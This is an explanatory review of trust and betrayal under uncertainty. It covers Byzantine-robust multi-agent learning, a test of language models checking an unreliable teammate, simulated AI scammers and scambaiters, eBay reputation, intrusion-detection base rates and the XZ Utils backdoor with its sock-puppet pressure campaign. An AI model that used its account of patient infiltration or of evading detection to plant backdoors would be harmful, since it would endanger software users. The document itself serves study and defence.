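Sahitaj and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which every signal occurs attracts nearby strategies if and only if it is strict. They also calculate how close strategies must be for every adjustment to point towards the equilibrium. In their simplest game, two equally common types each earn 2 by sending their own signal, and the receiver earns 2 by identifying the type. The guarantee covers starting strategies whose probabilities of wrong choices add up to less than 6.25%. If one type had a prior of 1%, their formula would lower this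 limit to 0.125%. When a type is rare, even a few stray signals from the common type change the posterior a great deal.

Learning can succeed far outside the guaranteed region, and in that game every run converged from every starting point. But every type in these experiments had a prior of at least 13%, so the experiments offer little guidance for a user whose counterparties are rarely malicious.

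### Teams that may contain an adversary

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each member of a team a hidden type, rather than planning for a fixed number of Byzantine faults. An adversarial member gains whatever the team loses. Li and colleagues train agents to act on the posterior over these types, whereas earlier methods trained them to do well on average over the prior. The agents can therefore cooperate with some teammates while guarding against another.

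An agent can't apply Bayes' rule directly because it doesn't know its teammates' strategies, so a neural network estimates which teammate is adversarial from the agent's past observations. During training, the adversary learns faster than the team, so the team trains against a nearly optimal attack.

Li and colleagues prove that in the long run acting on the posterior does at least as well as acting on the prior, because beliefs converge to the truth. This convergence requires the adversary to behave differently from a cooperative teammate. An adversary that copied its teammates perfectly would stay hidden, as malicious parties do in the early rounds of the trust game, but it would do no harm until it stopped copying them.

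They tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging game and a battle of four soldiers against three in the computer game StarCraft II. After training, they froze the team's strategy, took over each member in turn, and trained it to do as much damage as possible. In all three games the team came close to the highest reward achievable under attack, and did about as well as a team that knew who the adversary was. Without an adversary, it matched a standard method. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including random behaviour and corrupted observations, it beat the other methods by about 6% in the two simpler games and 25% in StarCraft.

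One of those other methods was the same algorithm without the beliefs, so comparing the two shows what the posterior contributes. In one battle the adversary moved forward, and two half-healthy soldiers trained without beliefs retreated as if help were coming, leaving a weaker one to die. Soldiers trained with beliefs were not fooled by such moves. The weak ones pulled back while a healthy one shielded them, and the group concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time.

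Training an adversary can uncover attacks that no researcher would have thought of, but it may miss the worst one. The tests also allow only one adversary, whose identity stays the same throughout an episode. They don't show whether the beliefs would stay accurate if two adversaries vouched for each other.

### Paying to check a teammate

In the Confidence Game experiment, a language model played the party whose honesty was in doubt. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) puts language models in the user's position, in an escape-room game for four agents. Three of the agents are copies of the same model, and the fourth is a script whose reliability Chen controls.

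Each agent holds the answer to one part of a password. It sees who has endorsed the answers to the other parts, but not the answers themselves. In each round it can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits one, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins. Nobody announces the scripted teammate's errors, so the models have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a death.

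Models differ in how cautious they are, so Chen compared each one with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. This table shows the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
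| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% once they had a record of reliable play. These figures include checks on the other copies of the model, so they measure trust in the whole team. After one early error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at the scripted teammate. The two Claude models spread theirs across the team, and Sonnet checked no more often than it did without the error.

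Gemini 2.5 Flash never stopped checking and had the lowest score in every condition. 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.1, which checked least, always scored highest. That ranking depends on the rules, since this game punishes delay heavily, and a game in which betrayal did more damage could reverse it.

The timing of errors also mattered. When the teammate was wrong in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at it, compared with 24% when the errors came in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that a model that only counted evidence would not react this way, because the number of errors is the same and the second one is more recent. The comparison is not quite even, because the average for the spread-out errors includes three games played before the second error. If the models had reacted to each error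 as they did in the other schedules, those three games would explain about a third of the gap for Sonnet and more than half for Opus.

In another schedule the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, like a malicious party that earns trust before betraying it. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at this teammate, compared with 55% at one that had been wrong at the start. GPT-5.1 did the opposite, aiming 92% at the teammate that had been right at first and 82% at the other.

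With only five or ten runs per condition, the differences between models are uncertain. The scripted teammate follows its schedule whatever the models do, which makes it a commitment type. Chen's results show how these models respond to a record of errors, but a teammate that watched for the checks to stop would be a harder test.

### When the malicious party is the one in doubt

Scammers also face a counterparty of unknown type, since the person answering may be a scambaiter, who poses as a victim to learn which bank accounts the scammer uses. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati et al., 2026) models such conversations with AI agents on both sides. The scammer starts with a prior ρ that the other party is a baiter. Each reply looks genuine, ambiguous or suspicious, and the scammer updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The scammer must eventually reveal an account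 to get paid, so it has to decide whether to continue, test the other party or give up.

In Satyam and colleagues' baseline, the scammer gains 100 from a successful scam, loses 5 for every turn spent on a baiter and loses 20 if it abandons the conversation. The baiter earns 3 per turn and 150 for capturing account details. They divide the scammer's belief into ten levels and solve backwards from the 25th turn, alternating between the two sides. To avoid endless swings like those in the trust game, they move each strategy only a fifth of the way towards its best reply at each step. The strategies converge in fewer than 50 steps. They then simulate 2,000 conversations for each setting.

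When 30% of targets are baiters posing as victims, the scammer earns 53 on average from a real victim and loses 32 to a baiter, for an overall average of 28. If those two averages stayed fixed, the scammer would break even when 62% of targets were baiters. Satyam and colleagues recalculate the strategies at each share of baiters and find that profits turn negative between 55% and 60%.

As the share of baiters rises from 5% to 80%, the share of conversations that scammers abandon rises from under 1% to 78%. Baiters then learn less from each conversation, and their success rate falls from 39% to 3.5%. Of all conversations, about 2% yield account details when 5% of targets are baiters, 7% when 30% are, and 3% when 80% are. Real victims who get drawn in are hardly safer, since scammers still extract payment from about half of them over most of the range.

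The break-even share depends heavily on assumed payoffs. If a successful scam brought in 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else stayed the same, the simple calculation would give 94%. Satyam and colleagues used records of more than 2,600 real conversations to calibrate only two costs and the rate at which scammers' targets first respond, and they assumed the other probabilities. The scammer in the model also knows the true share of baiters, which a real one would have to guess. A scammer that guessed too low would stay in conversations longer and expose more accounts.

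They also find that when both sides improve equally fast, better imitation by baiters outweighs better detection by scammers. The model's construction favours that result because scammers can detect baiters only through differences between baiters' and victims' replies, which perfect imitation removes by definition. Real scammers could look for evidence outside the conversation, for example by asking for a small payment first. A baiter would then have to either refuse and look suspicious or pay and fund the scam.

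## Evidence from markets, networks and real betrayals

Researchers assign players' types in the laboratory, but anyone who studies a betrayal in a market or computer network has to infer the culprit's type from conduct, as the user does. These cases have real stakes, however, and some of the malicious parties are far more patient than students paid €15 to take part in an experiment.

### The first bad rating

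After a sale on eBay, the buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative, and later buyers can read the ratings. In 2002 and 2003, eBay sellers of laptops, collectable coins and Beanie Baby toys typically saw their weekly sales grow by about 5% before their first negative rating and shrink by about 8% after it.

Whether buyers overreacted depends on what bad sellers do. Suppose that good sellers get a negative rating in 0.4% of sales and bad ones in 2%, and that these rates never change. A good seller then has a 38% chance of getting through 240 sales without a negative rating, and a bad one has less than a 1% chance. If a buyer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller is bad, that should fall to about 2.5% after 240 clean sales followed by one negative rating. This is still far below the 20% for a newcomer, so the negative rating should hardly matter.

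It did matter, which makes sense if buyers suspect that bad sellers take more care while their record is clean. Clean sales are then only weak evidence that a seller is good, while the first complaint is strong evidence that the seller is bad.

The sellers' later conduct supports the suspicion. Those with several negative ratings averaged 241 sales before the first one, but 189 between the first and the second. For laptop sellers the figures were 93 and 59. If each seller had a fixed type and always behaved the same way, the two gaps would be equal on average, however many bad sellers there were. The difference was statistically significant for laptops and gold coins, but not for silver coin sets or toys.

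The evidence is against the idea that buyers simply complain more readily once someone else has complained. Buyers who left a seller's first negative rating were not systematically more critical than those who left later ones. Sellers often retaliated with a negative rating of their own, but no more often against the first complaint than against the fifth. A student who read pairs of complaints without knowing their order found the later one nastier 51% of the time.

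So sellers probably did get worse. A reputation model explains this well, because in it a bad seller works hard to pass for a good one and stops once a complaint has revealed its type, as the weak chain store stops fighting entrants once it has shared a market. But a seller who moved further from the post office, or took on more orders than one person can pack, would get the same pattern of ratings without any change of motive.

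### Leaving with the money

By January 2004, 256 of 819 eBay sellers in the sample had stopped trading or no longer had a valid account. Among those whose records were still available, 4.4% of the last 25 ratings were negative, compared with 1.6% over their whole careers.

One seller had 22,755 positive ratings. She received 54 negative ratings over all her earlier sales and then 11 in her last 25. Those 11 raised her overall share of negative ratings only from 0.24% to 0.29%, but a buyer who looked only at the last 25 sales would have seen 44%. A long record of good conduct can therefore protect a seller who has started to cheat, unless buyers give recent sales more weight.

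She was an extreme case. The average departing seller received about one negative rating in their last 25 sales, compared with their normal 0.4. Someone who took the money and sent nothing would have received many more, so most of these departures look more like neglect than planned theft. But the average excludes 104 sellers whose accounts no longer existed, and the worst swindlers may be among them.

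Sellers could also build a reputation with little effort by buying first. The share of sellers who began mainly as buyers and later mainly sold ranged from 22% for laptops to 38% for toys. Many toy collectors were probably selling their collections. But it is easier to earn a good rating by paying promptly than by shipping goods, and a swindler can pay promptly as easily as an honest person can. In the terms of the audit game, a rating earned this way doesn't separate the two types.

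On darknet markets, where people trade drugs and stolen data anonymously, users call a planned departure of this kind an exit scam. The market's operator often holds buyers' payments until the goods arrive, and so can disappear with all of them at once. The more people trust the market, the more money the operator can take, as in the repeated trust game when the last deal is the largest.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

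A buyer on eBay can see a complaint, but a company looking for intruders in its network has to pick them out of a huge amount of ordinary activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out the consequences for an alarm system in a small office with a couple of dozen users.

The office's computers log a million records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of these events are intrusions, so the prior for any one event is 1 in 50,000. What happens next depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

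| Harmless events that set off an alarm | False alarms per day | Real alarms, if the system detects every intrusion | Real alarms, if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

The system in the last row detects every intrusion, and most people would call it at least 99% accurate, but it raises about 500 false alarms for every real one. A higher detection rate hardly helps, because there are only two intrusions a day to detect.

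Axelsson compared these figures with published tests. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than the 1 in 100,000 he thought necessary. Some detectors that look for signatures of past attacks came close to that rate, but their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. He expected operators to start ignoring a system long before 98% of its alarms were false, and cited studies of power stations and factories in which staff stopped trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

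An alarm that is usually false can still be worth investigating. In the checking game, the user loses 5 by checking and 100 from an unchecked attack, so the user should investigate any alarm with more than a 5% chance of being real. Alarms in the second row of the table are above that threshold, and those in the third are below it. If the user lost 1,000 from an attack, the third row would be above the threshold too. Axelsson's stricter standard is about the attention of a single employee who has other work to do.

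Several alarms about the same party can also overcome a low prior. With 70% detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one alarm leaves the probability of an intrusion at 1.4%, but two independent alarms raise it to 91%. In practice, the alarms may not be independent. A harmless but unusual program may set off the same alarm every night, and the tenth alarm then adds almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for a second alarm also doesn't help against an intruder who needs only one event to do the damage.

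Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day because he found real figures hard to get. He also treated the number as fixed, but in the checking game attackers would attack more often if they learned that nobody answers the alarm.

### Why scammers write implausible letters

Attackers face the same arithmetic. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from the fact that most people a scammer approaches will never pay. If a successful scam brings in G and a failed attempt costs C, approaching everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would pay exceeds

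C / (G + C)

This is the scammer's version of the trust threshold. If G is nine times C, the user in the running example should trust only when the counterparty is at least 90% likely to be benign, while the scammer needs only a 10% chance that the target will pay.

When fewer people than that would pay, the scammer has to choose targets. Herley considers a scammer who can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time, with G still nine times C. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer profits most by attacking about a quarter of everyone, which catches 82% of the possible victims. If only 1% would pay, the best plan is to attack 1.6% of the population, which catches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts actual victims by a factor of 24 and, by these figures, the scammer's profit by a factor of about 32.

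Email scammers may tell stories of stolen millions and corrupt West African officials to discourage replies from people who won't end up sending money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time whether or not any money arrives.

Suppose that a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would pay 2,000 each, and that corresponding with someone who backs out costs 20. A plausible letter draws replies from 90 of the 100 and from 1% of everyone else, so the scammer gains 180,000 from the victims and loses about 200,000 on the others. An absurd letter draws replies from only 50 of the victims and 100 other people, and earns 98,000. The absurd letter sorts people by type before the costly correspondence begins. The audit does something similar for the user, but here the sorting works against the people who reveal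 themselves.

Herley's evidence is thin. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country. That fits the theory, but scammers may just copy one another's letters. The collection is also probably missing convincing letters, because people send in only the emails they recognise as scams.

People can defend against scammers by pretending to be victims, which lowers the share of real victims among those who reply. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the density of victims from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the number of people robbed by a factor of 45, and reducing it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts it by a factor of 3,500. Satyam and colleagues' simulated scammers also gave up, but only once more than half of their targets were pretending. Herley's scammers are more sensitive because their victims are so rare.

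He adds that scammers don't know these densities either. He considers published estimates of how many people fall for scams little better than speculation, and a scammer can learn the true figure only by losing money on people who don't fall for the scam.

### Two years of useful work

The attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, took much more effort on a single target. Lasse Collin had maintained the program for years as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan began to help.

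*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first contribution to 29 October 2021. That contribution and the ones that followed were harmless. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain on the project's mailing list that Tan's improvements were waiting too long, and a "Dennis Ens" soon joined in. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," wrote Kumar. The two men's email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so both people were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. He replied that Tan might have a bigger role in future, and by the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. As The Intercept (2024) explains, a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval.

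Tan did nothing harmful with this power for more than a year. In March 2023 he published his first release and had Google's automated testing service send its bug reports to him. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Tan wrote more than 500 patches in total for several projects.

After the attack, Collin reviewed Tan's work on XZ commit by commit and published his notes on the project's website, Tukaani. He found some clumsy code and ordinary bugs, but judged nearly everything from before January 2024 to be sound. Much of it is still in the program. Sobel argued that an enemy who needs trust can be useful for a time, and that was true even here, although Collin needed weeks to check which parts he could keep.

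On 23 February 2024 Tan added a hidden backdoor, and a release containing it came out the next day. On affected systems, it would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. Developers of another Linux component were about to remove the link through which the backdoor reached the login program, and the *Timeline* reports speculation that this made Tan hurry. Within days the new version was causing errors, and Tan hid their cause with a false explanation and a second release. On 25 March a "Hans Jansen", who had contributed some groundwork in 2023 and otherwise left no trace online, asked the Debian project to adopt the second release.

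Three days later a programmer named Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately, and he made it public on 29 March. He was not investigating Tan when he found it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on test machines were using too much processor time. A login attempt that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own package. By the time he found the backdoor, it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

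### What Bayes' rule could have caught

Suppose that one in 10,000 helpful newcomers to projects like XZ is a patient attacker. The likelihood ratios below are guesses made with hindsight, but they show how the probability might have moved for someone who saw every sign:

| Period | What an observer could see | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to April 2022 | Useful contributions | 1 | 0.01% |
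| April to June 2022 | Strangers with no history demand a new maintainer | 20 | 0.2% |
| 2023 | Bug reports go to Tan, and he limits one automated test | 3 | 0.6% |
| March 2024 | Errors in the new release, and strangers urge Debian to adopt it | 10 | 5.7% |
| 28 March 2024 | Hidden code in the release | Extremely high | Near 100% |

Tan's useful contributions don't help distinguish a benign contributor from a patient attacker, because both would make them. They would be good evidence that Tan was not a vandal who strikes at the first chance. Once Collin had given Tan direct access, further contributions were also evidence against Tan wanting only that access, but not against Tan waiting for a better moment.

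With the running example's 10% threshold, a user would have kept trusting Tan until Freund's discovery. That threshold is far too high for software on so many machines. If a backdoor does 10,000 times as much harm as a volunteer's help does good, the threshold is about 0.01%. A maintainer who applied it strictly would have turned Tan away at the start, along with 9,999 honest volunteers for every attacker, and no hobby project could survive that. Collin, who decided whether to trust Tan, needed help with the work, while the loss from a backdoor would have fallen mostly on strangers.

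No one saw all the signs together, either. Collin read the emails, the change to the tests went to Google's service, and Debian's volunteers read the request to update. Each sign also had a possible innocent explanation. The *Timeline* acknowledges that two of the technical changes in 2023 may have been harmless when considered alone, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that Tan's broad involvement is hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic legitimate contributor.

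*Beneath the Mask* (2025) examines whether software could identify such people from their contribution records. Axelsson's arithmetic shows why this is difficult. If ten accounts in a million belong to patient attackers, a program that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else will flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Such a program might be accurate enough to choose whose code to review again, but not to accuse anyone.

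The alternative is to check the code without asking who wrote it. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), several participants said they assume that any change to their software could be malicious. Like the large deposit in the running example, this approach protects the user at any prior, but it requires someone to read every change carefully. A company can pay for that, but XZ had one main maintainer, who was already short of time. Participants in a later government meeting, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), still wanted to know who was behind their software and how far to trust them.

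### Betrayals that nobody finds

If the backdoor had slowed logins by only a hundredth of a second, Freund would probably not have noticed it, and anyone estimating the share of malicious contributors from the public record would still have counted Tan as benign.

The other evidence is also an imperfect measure of how many parties are malicious. A buyer who never discovers that a coin is fake doesn't complain, and one who does may keep quiet, since about 40% of negative ratings on eBay brought a negative rating in return. An honest seller may also look malicious if parcels are lost in the post.

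Discovering a betrayal doesn't settle the betrayer's type either. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the aim was money, espionage or sabotage. A swindler might have given up if maintainers had to prove their identity and could face prosecution, but an intelligence service could supply a false identity and ignore the threat of prosecution.

The *Timeline* calls the XZ attack the first known serious one of its kind. One known case is weak evidence of how many there have been. If two patient attackers had each faced a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of exactly one known case would be 50%. If ten had each faced a 10% chance, it would be 39%. One known case fits both scenarios almost equally well, though the second implies a prior five times as high and nine backdoors still in place.
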